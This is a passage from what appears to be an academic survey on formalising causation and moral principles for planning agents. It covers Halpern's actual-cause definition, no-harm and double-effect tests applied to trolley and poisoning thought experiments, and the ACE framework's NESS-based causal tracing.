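AC2 adds the set $W$ to the but-for test. In the Suzy and Billy example, Billy's rock did not in fact hit the bottle. If one holds that fact fixed and removes Suzy's throw, the bottle stays whole, so her throw is a cause. The same argument doesn't work for Billy, because one would have to hold fixed that Suzy's rock missed, when in fact it hit. Halpern and Pass (2025), in *Causality Without Causal Models*, summarise the idea as but-for causation conditional on something true.

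The earlier versions also allowed $W$ to take values that it did not actually have. In an example from Halpern, a prisoner dies if either A loads B's gun and B shoots, or C loads and fires his own gun. A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, and C kills the prisoner. The 2001 definition wrongly counts A's loading as a cause of the death, because it lets us suppose that B shot and C did not. The 2005 definition blocks this result with an extra condition. The modified definition doesn't need that condition because it holds $W$ at its actual values.

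A planning task can be turned into a causal model of this kind. Each action in the plan gets a slot variable with two values, "act" and "skip". Each fact gets a variable for every step, and each scheduled event gets a variable for whether the event took effect. The equations come from the rules for running a plan.

In the two-poisons plan, neither dose is a cause by itself, because the victim dies from the other one whatever else one holds fixed. The two doses together are a cause, and each is *part of* a cause. Halpern reaches the same result for a forest fire in which lightning and an arsonist's match would each have been enough. He remarks that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of one under his definition. (The NESS account, by contrast, counts each dose as a cause in its own right.)

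In Shooting Match, Victor is already dead at time 2, so Barney's shot has no effect. If we hold fixed that Barney's shot has no effect and set Adam's slot to "skip", Victor lives. Adam's shot is therefore an actual cause of the death, although his plan passes the no-harm test. The equations for Shooting Match have the same form as those for a variant of the bottle story in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018), *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, where Billy is ready to throw but does so only if Suzy doesn't.

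This result depends on the model including a variable for whether Barney's shot took effect. In a model with only Adam's action and Victor's condition at each step, Victor would be dead at step 2 whatever Adam did, and there would be no useful variable to hold fixed. Adam's shot would then not be a cause under Halpern's definition either.

In the spoiled-medicine plan, spoiling the medicine is an actual cause of the patient being ill at the end, with nothing held fixed. Giving him the medicine is not a cause, because he would have stayed ill without it. The no-harm test and the definition of actual cause agree here. The agent caused the patient to stay ill, and neither method implies that the agent made him ill in the first place.

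One reason not to treat the definition as final is that its result can depend on which variables the modeller chooses. Halpern describes an engineer who flips a switch so that a train takes the right-hand track instead of the left-hand one. The tracks rejoin further on, so the train arrives either way. If a single variable records which track the train took, flipping the switch is not a cause of its arrival. If the model instead has two variables, "train on the left track" and "train on the right track", flipping the switch is a cause. This is because one can now hold the first variable at "no" and leave the switch unflipped, which puts the train on neither track, so it never arrives. Halpern's remedy is to disregard imagined situations that are less normal than the actual one, which requires the modeller to rank situations by normality as well.

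Halpern also writes that he knows of no convincing way to show that any definition is the right one. *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026) reports that there is still no universal definition and that some researchers have stopped looking for one, preferring several definitions for different purposes. According to *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026), work on causes in sequences of actions has mostly assumed that the world changes in discrete steps. The paper proposes two definitions for worlds where some quantities change continuously.

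### If a plan fails, its actions caused the harm

Lindner and colleagues do not relate their test to Halpern's definition of actual cause, but doing so takes only a few lines. The claim to prove is that if a plan fails the no-harm test, some set of its actions is an actual cause of a harmful fact.

If a plan fails the no-harm test, its final state contains a harmful fact $f$, and there is a set $K$ of actions such that $f$ would be absent if the agent skipped all of them. We take the slot variables of $K$ as the candidate cause.

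- AC1 holds, because the agent performed the actions in $K$ and $f$ holds at the end.
- AC2 holds with $W$ empty. Setting every slot in $K$ to "skip" gives exactly the shortened plan, and $f$ is absent from its final state.
- AC3 may not hold yet. If a smaller part of $K$ also satisfies AC2, replace $K$ with that part, and repeat until no smaller part does. This must stop, because $K$ is finite. It can't stop at the empty set, because if no action changes and everything else keeps its actual value, $f$ still holds.

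The set that remains satisfies all three conditions. $\blacksquare$

The original $K$ needs nothing held fixed. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, call such a cause a but-for cause even if it consists of several variables, so the two poisons together are a but-for cause of the death. Only a smaller set found in the last step might need something held fixed, as in Halpern's forest fire example. If the model has separate variables for "fire from lightning alone", "fire from the match alone" and "fire from both", holding the first two at "no" makes the lightning and the match each a cause. The same would happen with variables for death from arsenic alone, from cyanide alone and from both.

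The converse is false, because Adam's shot is an actual cause of the harm but his plan passes the no-harm test. The converse would be true in a model with only the slot variables and the final facts. In such a model, every slot outside $K$ already has the value "act", so holding it at that value has no effect beyond that of leaving out $K$, and AC2 reduces to the no-harm test. AC2 and the no-harm test can therefore disagree only because of what happens between the agent's actions and the final state.

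Judged by Halpern's definition, the no-harm test can wrongly pass a plan whose actions caused a harm, but it never fails a plan whose actions caused none.

This guarantee is useful only if the equations are correct. Under the faulty published version of the skip rule, the robot that fetches a ladder before the storm would count as having caused the flood. The derivation would still be valid, because the causal model would also contain the faulty rule.

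Limiting the values to "act" and "skip" also matters, because this restriction introduces the moral distinction between doing harm and allowing it into the test. If every slot, including the empty ones at the end of a plan, could take any available action as its value, the bystander's failure to pull the switch would be a but-for cause of the five deaths. For alternatives no longer than the padded plan, the no-harm test would then become the Asimovian test.

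*A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus* (Liu and Belle, 2025) defines causes in a similar way but removes only an initial stretch of the action history. It too drops any later action that has become impossible. Because a history of $n$ actions has only $n$ initial stretches, a program needs on the order of $n \log n$ simulations to find the cause, whereas the no-harm test may need $2^n - 1$.

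The saving has a drawback, as one of their own examples shows. An agent picks up a fragile object and drops it, and it breaks. The agent then picks up a sturdy object, chills it until it is brittle, and drops that too. Under their definition, the first three actions caused at least one object to be broken, even though the third, picking up the sturdy object, broke nothing. Removing only the first two actions wouldn't prevent the outcome, because the second object would still break. Removing the third as well makes the chilling and the second drop impossible. A method that may leave out any actions can leave out just the two drops.

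### Recording who did what

A modeller can correct some of the wrong verdicts by adding facts. Adding the permanent fact "the hand has been injured" makes the injure-and-heal plan fail the test, but it also makes the test stricter, in the same way as in the boiler example.

A permanent fact such as "Victor has been killed" doesn't help with Shooting Match, because it is true at the end whether Adam or Barney kills him. The new fact has to include either the time of the killing or the killer.

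Suppose the modeller adds the fact "Victor was dead by time 1". This would be false without Adam's shot, so the plan now fails the no-harm test. The modeller has to add such a fact for every harm at every step, which makes 500 extra facts for ten harms in a plan of fifty steps. And because the test uses only the sign of a value, it would treat bringing a death forward by one step exactly like cutting a life short by decades.

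The alternative, "Adam has killed Victor", is easy to add when the agent's own action kills the victim. In the switch story, however, the agent only moves a lever. The modeller would have to work out by hand who killed whom and encode it as three facts: that the lever is where the agent put it, that the tram is on the left track for that reason, and that the man died because the tram was there. A second pull on the lever would have to cancel the first fact, provided that the tram had not yet passed.

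Liu and Belle object to the extra variables in Halpern-Pearl models on the same ground. They say that a variable meaning "this action caused the goal" seems to be "cheating in some sense". They also find it unclear how many such variables are needed when two competing processes each have several actions and those actions interleave.

Krarup and colleagues automate part of the work. For each bad fact $p$, their program adds a fact $\textit{produced}_p$. Any action that has $p$ as an effect makes $\textit{produced}_p$ true, and any action that removes $p$ makes it false. A plan may not end in a state where $p$ and $\textit{produced}_p$ both hold. This rule gives the right answer for Shooting Match, since Adam's shot produces Victor's death. It allows the spoiled-medicine plan, because neither spoiling the medicine nor giving it has illness as an effect. It would also allow the two-poisons plan,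 where the drinking causes the death. And unless shooting requires a living target, the rule counts someone who shoots a corpse as having produced the death.

One could instead change the test and leave the description alone. The program would record which events took effect in the full plan. When it ran a shortened version, it could also suppress events that had no effect in the full plan. Suppressing Barney's shot would keep Victor alive in the shortened version, so Adam's plan would fail the test. The modeller wouldn't need to add anything, but the program would have to try more combinations. However, a test that detects preemption correctly can give worse moral verdicts.

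### Causing harm and acting wrongly

Suppose a wildfire will reach a field at time 2 and then a village. Firefighters burn the field at time 1, so that the wildfire finds no fuel and the village survives. The harmful fact "the field has burnt" holds at the end whether or not they act, so the plan passes the no-harm test. The case has the same causal structure as Shooting Match, since the firefighters burnt the field before the wildfire could, just as Adam killed Victor before Barney could. A do-no-harm principle based on Halpern's definition would forbid both plans, while the no-harm test permits both. Most people would want to permit the firefighters' plan and forbid Adam's, so they must be relying on something other than causation, such as the firefighters' reason for acting or the good they achieved.

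Self-defence is another case in which someone may permissibly cause harm. Christie, in *Causation and Liability to Defensive Harm*, explains the standard view that some attackers become *liable* to harm, meaning that they lose their moral protection against it, so a victim who harms them to avert the threat does not wrong them. If a robot pushes an attacker away and bruises him, it has caused the bruise under any theory of causation, so the no-harm test forbids the push whichever theory it uses.

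Some wrongs cause no harm. Christie describes an unjust firing squad of six riflemen in which only two have real bullets, and none of them knows which two. The four with blanks cause no harm, but they have made the same choice as the other two. In another case, which Christie takes from Victor Tadros, Veronica and Wilma each write to a hit man asking him to kill Dan. Wilma's letter gets lost in the post, and the hit man acts on Veronica's. Wilma has tried to have a man killed, even though the outcome would have been the same without her letter.

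Philosophers disagree about how much the causal difference matters in such cases. Jeff McMahan and Michael Otsuka hold that only people who actually contribute to a threat are liable to defensive harm. They compare people who took the same risk but did not contribute to lucky gamblers, who may keep their winnings. Christie replies that a gamble is fair only if the gambler knows what counts as losing. The riflemen knew that they might kill someone, but the dispute is about whether firing a real bullet should take away more of their moral protection than firing a blank. Christie seems right that the comparison assumes its conclusion, though a better argument might still support the same view.

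Caesar's assassins raise a related problem, since each contributed to the killing but it would have happened without any one of them. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, Parfit (1984) argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. He withdrew the argument in a 1988 draft, *What We Together Do*, writing that "the mistake was mine". *Overdetermination and Obligation* also rejects the argument, and argues that the wrong lies in the intentions of those who act. If that is correct, no test based only on actions and their effects could identify what the assassins did wrong.

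Unruh distinguishes causation from difference-making and gives weight to both. On this view, there is a moral reason against an act if it does harm, and another if someone ends up harmed who would not otherwise have been. Other considerations may outweigh either reason, so neither settles whether the act is permissible. Adam has the first kind of reason not to shoot, even though Victor will die anyway. Suppose a third person, Claire, could stop Adam but not Barney. She would do no harm by standing aside, and she can't save Victor, so Unruh's view does not imply that she has either kind of reason to step in.

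People can also be blameworthy for actions they could not have avoided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) states the traditional principle that people are morally responsible for what they did only if they could have done otherwise. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate possibilities and moral responsibility*, argued against this principle by describing situations in which something guarantees that a person will act in a certain way but plays no part in causing the action. In a standard example, Black wants Jones to commit a crime and has a device that will make him do it if he shows any sign of deciding against it. Jones decides to commit the crime on his own, so the device never operates. Jones seems fully responsible even though he could not have done otherwise.

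The idle device has the same role as Barney. If a modeller represents it as an exogenous event, Jones's plan passes the no-harm test, because the crime would have happened anyway. Under Halpern's definition, the modeller can hold fixed that the device did nothing, so Jones's action is a cause. The cases differ in that Adam could have put down his gun, so even the traditional principle allows one to blame him, whereas Jones could not have avoided committing the crime.

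Defenders of the principle reply that Jones did have a slight alternative. As *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise* explains, the device needs some prior sign that Jones is about to decide against the crime, such as a moment of hesitation, and whether to give that sign was still up to him. This "flicker of freedom" reply resembles the modeller's repair of Shooting Match. Both rely on a more specific fact that would have been different, "Jones did it without being forced" in Jones's case and "Adam has killed Victor" in Shooting Match.

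## Harm used as a means and harm as a side effect

The no-harm test forbids both throwing the switch and pushing the man off the bridge. To distinguish the two, as double effect does, a program has to check whether the death is a means to saving the five or only a side effect.

### Deleting an effect

Lindner and colleagues define this relation by comparing plans, as in the no-harm test, but they delete only an effect instead of whole actions. Let $\pi$ be a plan that reaches its goal, $g$ a fact that the goal requires, and $m$ any fact. Then $m$ is a *means* to $g$ if deleting the effect $m$ from some set of actions in $\pi$ gives a plan that ends without $g$.

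The definition uses the phrase "some set" because a plan can produce the same fact more than once. Suppose a robot's goal is to make an object visible, and it switches on a lamp and lights a candle. Each action has the effect of lighting the room. If the program deletes this effect from only one action, the other still lights the room. The program must delete the effect from both actions to leave the object in the dark.

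Always deleting every occurrence would not work either. Suppose pressing a button has the effect "pressed", and an exogenous event then toggles a light and releases the button. If a robot presses twice, the light ends in the state it started in. Deleting both effects gives the same result, but deleting only one changes the light's final state. The program therefore has to try deleting every non-empty selection of occurrences, and an effect that appears $k$ times has $2^k - 1$ of them.

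The definition mentions only the actions in the plan, which is too narrow if it excludes exogenous events. Suppose a bomber plants a time bomb in a market. The explosion at time 1 kills civilians, and at time 2 the enemy surrenders if civilians have died. The explosion and the surrender are both exogenous events, so none of the bomber's own actions has a death as an effect. The program then has no deaths to delete, and the deaths would not count as a means to the surrender. They do count if the program can also delete the effects of events, and the calculations below assume that it can.

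### The five conditions of double effect

A plan is permissible under the **do-no-instrumental-harm** principle if no harmful fact in its final state is a means to any part of the goal. Lindner and colleagues make this one of five conditions in their version of **double effect**:

1. No action in the plan is bad in itself.
2. At least one goal fact has a positive value.
3. No goal fact has a negative value.
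4. The plan is permissible under do-no-instrumental-harm.
5. The values of all the facts in the final state add up to more than zero.

| Condition | Pull the switch | Push the man |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No bad action | met (*pull* is worth 0) | not met (*push* is worth −1) |
| 2. A good goal | met (five alive, +5) | met (five alive, +5) |
| 3. No bad goal | met | met |
| 4. No harmful means | met | not met |
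| 5. Positive total | met (5 − 1 = 4) | met (5 − 1 = 4) |

In the switch story, deleting the man's death leaves the trolley on the side track, and the five still survive. In the footbridge encoding, *push* has the single effect "dead on the track". Without that effect, the big man is still on the bridge at time 1, so the trolley kills the five. His death is therefore a means to saving them.

Doing nothing ends with a total of −4 in both stories. It isn't a plan for saving the five, so the principle does not strictly apply to it. If one applied the conditions anyway, doing nothing would fail the fifth condition, and the person on the footbridge would have no permissible option.

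Checking whether a plan satisfies do-no-instrumental-harm or double effect is co-NP-complete, like the no-harm test. A short proof that a plan fails do-no-instrumental-harm consists of a harmful fact and the occurrences to delete. The other four conditions of double effect can be checked in polynomial time. To prove hardness for double effect, Lindner and colleagues adapt the earlier construction from 3SAT and give the goal fact the value 2, so that the plan has a good goal and a positive total value.

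Do-no-instrumental-harm objects only to some harms, but it can still forbid a plan that passes the no-harm test. Lindner and colleagues give an abstract example, which a story about a garden can illustrate. A robot wants to win a prize for symmetry. The garden has an old tree, whose loss is harmful, and a young tree, whose loss is neutral. The robot fells both. A judge then visits and awards the prize if both trees are standing or both are down. During the same visit, the council would fell the old tree anyway. The plan passes the no-harm test because the old tree is lost whatever the robot leaves out. But if the program deletes only the robot's felling of the old tree, the judge finds one tree standing and gives no prize. Losing the old tree is therefore a means to the prize.

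The firefighters who burn a field to save a village are a more natural case. Their plan also passes the no-harm test, but it fails do-no-instrumental-harm because the fire would reach the village if the field were not burnt. This verdict seems wrong. It follows from the fourth condition, which forbids even a small harm as a means to a great good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that surgeons amputate limbs to save lives, and it says that a blanket ban on using harm as a means misreads double effect.

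### Separating the death from the body on the track

The fourth condition rules out the push only because the encoding treats the big man's position and whether he is alive as a single fact. If the modeller records them separately, *push* has the effects "man on the track" and "man dead", and only the second is harmful. When the program deletes "man dead", the man is on the track alive, his body still stops the trolley, and the five live, so his death is no longer a means to saving them. If the modeller also gives *push* the value zero, the plan meets all five conditions, and double effect permits pushing him.

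This encoding is arguably closer to the story, in which the big man's weight stops the trolley and his death contributes nothing. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, compares a tram driver who steers towards one man instead of five with a judge who frames an innocent man to calm a mob. If the man on the track survived, the driver would not get out and kill him with a crowbar. The judge needs the innocent man dead, and would have to find another way to kill him if he survived. By this standard, the person who pushes the big man off the footbridge resembles the driver, because nobody would need to kill the big man if he survived stopping the trolley.

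The *problem of closeness* is the worry that, if we divide intentions finely enough, an agent hardly ever needs to intend harm (Stuchlik, 2021, *The Closeness Problem*). In Foot's example, a fat man is stuck in the mouth of a cave, trapping a party of explorers as the water rises. They have dynamite, and they might argue that they intend only to blast him out of the cave and merely foresee his death. Foot finds this argument ridiculous, but asks how close a harm must be to what we aim at for it to count as intended. Jonathan Bennett raised the same difficulty for terror bombing, arguing that the bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war is over, and so need not intend their deaths (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993, *Quinn on Double Effect*).

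Moschella (2023), in *Contextualizing, Clarifying, and Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect*, defends the doctrine and accepts a fine distinction between what an agent intends and what he only foresees. On this view, a soldier who throws himself on a grenade intends to absorb the shrapnel, not to die, even if he is almost certain to die. That seems plausible, but someone who shoved the soldier onto the grenade could likewise claim to have intended only that the soldier's body absorb the shrapnel, and most people would say that this person used the soldier's death or injury as a means.

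Chappell (2013) argues in *What have I done?* that our ordinary shared understanding of what counts as doing an action should settle what the agent intends. The combined fact "dead on the track" could be seen as a record of that understanding. But the understanding may already contain a moral verdict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites research by Joshua Knobe in which people were more likely to say that someone brought about a result intentionally when they disapproved of the result. A modeller who thinks pushing is wrong may therefore be more inclined to combine the two facts, and the program would then only return the modeller's own opinion.

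Quinn (1989), in *Actions, intentions, and consequences*, tries to avoid the question of closeness. He holds that it is harder to justify deliberately involving someone in a plan in a way that brings them harm, whether or not one intends the harm itself. Someone who pushes the big man off the footbridge certainly intends his body to block the trolley, and that involvement kills him. Fischer and colleagues object that the category is too wide. Suppose Jack wants to ask Mary out without Sam watching, so he lies to send Sam to a coffeehouse, and a drunk driver kills Sam on the way. Jack deliberately involved Sam in his plan, and Sam died as a result, but Jack hardly aimed at evil. One could narrow the category by requiring the harm to come from exactly the aspect of the involvement that was useful. This excludes Jack, but it arguably excludes the terror bomber too, since only the appearance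 of death was useful to her.

A program can apply a test similar to Quinn's. In *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative* (Lindner and Bentzen, 2018), the modeller lists which events affect which people. On the paper's first reading of "means", an action treats someone as a means if it causes an event that affects them and that event is a but-for cause of the goal. The action is permissible only if, for each person treated this way, some goal benefits them and no goal affects them negatively. If the modeller records that being on the track affects the big man, this rule forbids the push even when his death is a separate fact in the model. The rule permits amputating a leg to save the patient, because the patient benefits from the goal.

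Unfortunately, it also forbids buying bread. Paying the baker affects him and gets the customer bread, but the customer's only goal is to have the bread, which does nothing for the baker. Quinn's version avoids this result because it applies only when involving someone harms them.

### What the total includes

The fifth condition adds up everything in the final state, including facts that the plan did not affect. Another of Foot's cases shows how this can go wrong. To make money, merchants sell cooking oil they know is poisonous. The deaths are only a side effect, but Foot says that the merchants are still murderers and that defenders of double effect can agree.

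Suppose a village has 100 people, each worth +1 alive and −1 dead, and the merchants' income is worth +1. Selling oil is a neutral action. If ten villagers die, the total is 90 − 10 + 1 = 81, so the plan meets all five conditions. It would still meet them with 50 deaths, because the total would be 50 − 50 + 1 = 1. The error can also turn a permitted plan into a forbidden one. If the description of the switch story included ten earlier deaths elsewhere, worth −10, the total after pulling the switch would fall from 4 to −6, and double effect would forbid saving the five.

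One fix is to subtract the total that doing nothing would produce. The merchants' score becomes 81 − 100 = −19, while pulling the switch scores 4 − (−4) = 8, with or without the earlier deaths. Moschella would object to any such sum, because on her view proportionality isn't a utilitarian calculation. She asks whether one would still divert the trolley if the person on the side track were one's eight-year-old daughter and the five were escaped murderers. A modeller could change the numbers to reflect this, but only after settling the moral question.

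### A logic of intentions and beliefs

In Lindner and colleagues' version, an agent's intentions are its goals. In *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017) represent intentions separately. Their *deontic cognitive event calculus* is a logic for events and their effects, with operators for what an agent knows, believes, intends and ought to do. An action complies with double effect if it is not forbidden, its net value exceeds a threshold $\gamma$, the agent intends at least one good effect and no bad one, and no bad effect is a means to a good one. They leave for future work a further condition, that the agent would rather not have had to act.

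They add up values at every moment up to a chosen horizon, so a temporary harm counts even if the agent later repairs it. They also count only the facts that the action starts or ends, which avoids the error about the merchants. But read literally, their formula cannot permit switching the trolley, because only deaths have a value in their model and switching cannot end a death that has not yet happened. They simulate the story both with and without the action, so they presumably mean to count the deaths it prevents.

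Govindarajulu and Bringsjord test whether a harm is a means by removing every statement about the people and things involved in it and checking whether the good effect still follows. Under this test, the death of the big man pushed onto the track counts as a means, even though "dead" and "position" are separate facts in their model. Removing him removes his body as well as his death, so nothing stops the trolley. But the test can remove too much. Suppose the person on the side track had earlier given the bystander the key to the switch. Removing that person also removes the key, so the death counts as a means although it is still a side effect. They concede that their definition is far from perfect.

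They also sketch a simpler test for ordinary planners, in which one fact is a means to another if an action requires the first fact and a later action produces the second. If a robot breaks a window, climbs through it to fetch a cat, and then waters the plants, the test would count the broken window as a means to watering the plants. Lindner and colleagues criticise the sketch for ignoring that different actions can serve different parts of a goal and that several actions can jointly cause something.

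In the two trolley simulations, only the means condition distinguished switching from pushing. The conditions about intention matter in another example, in which two self-driving cars have the same values and available actions, and each must hit either a person or a dog. Both hit the dog, but one has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so, so only the other car complies with double effect.

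Checking this requires access to a system's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord say that nobody could verify a complete black box, and that asking it what it intends would mean relying on its honesty. Their logic is also hard to automate. A program can always finish checking double effect for plans with a finite list of facts and actions, though it may take a very long time. But their logic includes first-order logic, and no program can decide every question of proof in that. *On Quantified Modal Theorem Proving for Modeling Ethics* (Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Peveler, 2019) outlines an algorithm to automate some of the proofs.

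### Triple effect and the looping track

In *Agent Morality via Counterfactuals in Logic Programming*, Pereira and Saptawijaya distinguish means from side effects without an operator for intention. They write a case as a set of if-then rules and ask whether the goal would have failed if the harm had not occurred. For terror bombing, the rules run from bombing to civilian deaths, from the deaths to terror, and from terror to the end of the war. The deaths are a means because the war would not end without them. In tactical bombing, destroying a military target ends the war, and a separate rule links the bombing to the deaths. The war would still end if no civilians died, so their deaths are a side effect.

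If two allied countries both bomb civilians, and either set of deaths would end the war, both sets have to be blocked together. The program can do this, but only if the user chooses that combination, whereas Lindner and colleagues' definition covers all combinations. The test also has the problem of closeness. If terror followed from civilians *seeming* dead, and the bombing caused that appearance separately from their deaths, the program would permit terror bombing.

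Unlike the other two accounts, this one includes a method for inferring what happened from what someone observed. In one example, a forest fire might be explained by lightning from a storm alone, or by both a storm and a barbecue. "Without the lightning, there would have been no fire" is true on the first explanation and false on the second. Whether a harm was a means can also depend on which explanation one accepts.

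Pereira and Saptawijaya also apply their method to *triple effect*, a doctrine the philosopher Frances Kamm proposed for cases such as the looping track. A bystander can divert a trolley away from five people onto a side track that loops back towards them, but the trolley would hit a man on the loop, and his body would stop it. Hitting him is the means of saving the five, so double effect forbids diverting the trolley. Yet in a study they cite, 56% of respondents thought diverting it was permissible. Kamm distinguishes acting *in order to* hit the man, which triple effect forbids, from acting *because* one will hit him, which it can permit.

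Pereira and Saptawijaya's program permits the diversion if no action was needed to put the man on the loop, but forbids it if the bystander also has to push him there. This test differs from Kamm's distinction, because an agent who diverted the trolley in order to hit a man already on the loop would pass. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord can represent that agent's intention directly. Dropping their means condition while keeping the ban on intending harm gives something close to triple effect.

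### Does intention affect permissibility?

Suppose an enemy of the man on the side track throws the switch to kill him and does not care about the five. The action and all its effects are the same as before, but the goal is now "man dead", so the plan fails the second and third conditions, and double effect forbids it.

Many philosophers reject this conclusion. They would say that the enemy's intention shows what kind of person he is, but that he should still throw the switch. If his intention made the act impermissible, an onlooker would seem to have a reason to stop him and let five people die. In *Physician-Assisted Suicide*, Thomson calls the argument from double effect against assisted suicide a bad one. T. M. Scanlon holds that an intention to harm can reveal a fault in how someone deliberated, but does not make an otherwise permissible act wrong.

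In *Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon acknowledges the appeal of the opposite view, that an agent's intention can make an act wrong. In one of his cases, doctors give a scarce drug to five patients, and a sixth dies without it. In another, they withhold the drug from one patient so that he will die and they can use his organs to save five. Scanlon finds it extremely plausible, at first sight, that the second is wrong because the doctors intend the death. But a critic can explain the difference without appealing to intention. The five in the first case need the drug, whereas the five in the second need only the patient's organs, to which they have no claim while he is alive.

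Foot also offers an explanation that does not depend on intention, which is that the duty not to injure people is stronger than the duty to help them. The tram driver will injure someone either way, so he should injure as few as possible. The judge would injure one man to help others, which the stronger duty forbids. This explains Foot's two cases well, but a bystander at the switch will injure no one unless he throws it. If he does, he injures one person to help five, so Foot's distinction seems to forbid what many people think permissible.

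Moschella gives three reasons why intention matters. Our choices shape our character in a way that their side effects do not. We also fully control our choices, while their effects depend partly on other things. Finally, absolute prohibitions can apply only to what we intend, because nobody can avoid every unintended harm to something valuable. Even an evening spent writing may damage a friendship. Scanlon could accept the first reason as a point about character. The third does not rule out an absolute ban on *causing* certain harms. If the ban does not cover merely allowing them, we can always obey it by doing nothing. Quinn's rationale looks stronger because it concerns the victim. Someone who uses another person as a means treats that person as available for their own purposes.

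Markoč (2016), in *It's Not the Thought that Counts*, agrees with Thomson and Scanlon but finds the best-known arguments for their view flawed, including those based on how odd it is to consider one's own intentions when deciding what to do. Markoč thinks the strongest evidence for their view is that nobody has managed to justify the opposite one.

The distinction between means and side effects can also be kept without relying on intention. Nye (2013), in *Objective Double Effect and the Avoidance of Narcissism*, states the doctrine roughly as a claim about causing or allowing harm as a means, not about intending it. In the planning version, this would mean dropping the second and third conditions and changing the fourth to test whether a harm is a means to any *good fact* in the final state, whatever the agent's goal. With the original encodings, the modified test still permits throwing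 the switch and forbids pushing the man, and it permits the man's enemy to throw the switch just as it permits anyone else.

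## Tracing causes when several events would each suffice

A test that removes part of a plan can miss a real cause when several events would each have been enough for the outcome. A research group at Sorbonne University instead starts from the harm and traces the actual events back to somebody's action. Fiona Berreby, Gauvain Bourgne and Jean-Gabriel Ganascia published an early program of this kind in 2015. The group later developed this work into a framework called ACE, for "action, causality, ethics".

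### Deaths written into the action

Sarmiento and colleagues complain that most programs in machine ethics have no way to work out what an action causes. Some list the man's death as an effect of pulling the lever. Pulling the lever then looks much like shooting someone, and a principle that forbids acts that are bad in themselves may forbid it only because of how the modeller described it. Other programs compare only the first and last states, the method by which the agent at the switch is blamed for the hitman's killing. They count HERA among the few exceptions, but it relies on the but-for test.

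They think the field's usual examples make the problem hard to see. In a trolley story, the outcomes are certain, very few actions are possible, and only one agent acts. When other agents can also act, possibly at the same time, attributing every change to one agent is bound to produce errors.

They fix this by describing the lever as affecting only the trolley's movement and letting a program trace the rest. In ACE, the user describes the domain and lists who does what and when. An "event motor" computes what happens, a "causal motor" finds what caused what, and another part applies ethical principles to the result. For a new problem, the user rewrites only the description and the list of actions.

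### A necessary element of a sufficient set

The causal motor uses Richard Wright's *NESS test* (necessary element of a sufficient set). A condition is a cause of an outcome if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held and were together sufficient for the outcome, and the set would not have been sufficient without it. The outcome might still have happened without the condition, because a second sufficient set may have been present. In the two-poisons plan, "arsenic in the cup, victim drinks" is one such set and "cyanide in the cup, victim drinks" is another, so each poison is a cause.

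Sarmiento and colleagues apply the test to plans using an *action language*, a notation for how events change facts, much like a planning description. They call a fact that can change over time a *fluent*. An exogenous event occurs as soon as its triggering condition holds, instead of at a set time. Several events can occur in the same step.

An event may have fewer effects than its description lists, as when someone presses a light switch but the light is already on. The program therefore records as an event's *actual effects* only those facts that were not already true. It relies mainly on this record to handle cases of preemption.

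An event $e$ at time $t$ is a *direct cause* of a fact $f$ at a later time $t'$ if:

1. $f$ was false at time $t$;
2. $e$ by itself was enough to make $f$ true at the next step;
3. $f$ stayed true from then until $t'$.

If the outcome depends on a combination of facts, the program finds every minimal set of true facts that guarantees the outcome and collects the direct causes of those facts. Sarmiento and colleagues illustrate this with a circuit inspired by Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. Someone is strapped to electrodes, and the circuit has a power source and three switches in parallel. Switch 1 is closed at the start. At step 0, people open switch 1 and close switch 2. At step 1, they close switch 3 and turn on the power.

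The shock requires the power and at least one closed switch, so the two smallest sets are the power with switch 2 and the power with switch 3. The direct causes are turning on the power, closing switch 2 and closing switch 3. Only turning on the power is a but-for cause.

A direct cause is often an exogenous event, which nobody can be held responsible for. The program then searches for the causes of that event's triggering condition and repeats this until it reaches an agent's action or the initial state. This requires only the history that occurred, whereas the no-harm test may require running many shortened versions of a plan.

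The group wrote the causal motor in *answer set programming*, in which a user states facts and rules and a solver finds the sets of conclusions that fit them. Three theorems establish that the program is sound and complete, meaning that it reports an event as a direct cause of a condition, as a cause through a chain, or as a cause of another event exactly when the mathematical definition does. The theorems require each condition to be written as a list of alternatives, none of them redundant. They can't show that the definition matches what a court or a moral philosopher means by a cause, and the evidence for that consists of examples.

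### Two factories and a lake

The earlier duplication example, in which two factories foul a village's drinking water, shows how the tracing works. One factory makes internet-connected speakers, and the other makes life-saving medicines. The medicine factory normally treats its wastewater, but its treatment plant has been broken since the start of the month. Either factory's waste alone is now enough to raise the lake's pollution to the level at which the village's water plant can no longer clean the water.

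The model has two actions and two exogenous events:

- Starting speaker production creates jobs for villagers and speaker waste, $w_s$.
- Starting medicine production creates doses of medicine and medicine waste, $w_m$.
- A discharge pollutes the lake. It occurs when $w_s \lor (w_m \land b)$ holds, where $b$ means that the treatment plant is broken.
- The water plant fails when the lake is polluted, which leaves the village without water.

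In the first case the speaker factory starts, and the medicine factory follows a few hours later. In the second case they start together.

| Step | Speakers first | Both together |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | speaker production starts | both productions start |
| 1 | discharge pollutes the lake; medicine production starts | discharge pollutes the lake |
| 2 | water plant fails; a second discharge enters the polluted lake | water plant fails |
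| 3 | village has no water | village has no water |

To trace the first case, the program starts from the missing water at step 3. Its direct cause is the failure of the water plant at step 2, and the plant failed because the lake was polluted. The discharge at step 1 polluted the lake, and at that moment the only waste came from the speaker factory. Starting speaker production is therefore a cause of the harm. Starting medicine production helped trigger the discharge at step 2, but that discharge had no actual effect because the lake was already polluted. Starting medicine production is therefore not a cause.

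In the second case, the discharge at step 1 has two sufficient sets behind it. One contains only the speaker waste. The other contains the medicine waste and the broken treatment plant. Both factories are therefore causes, and so is the breakdown. (Sarmiento and colleagues list all three as a single sufficient set, but their own definition requires the smallest sets, of which there are two. The list of causes is the same either way.)

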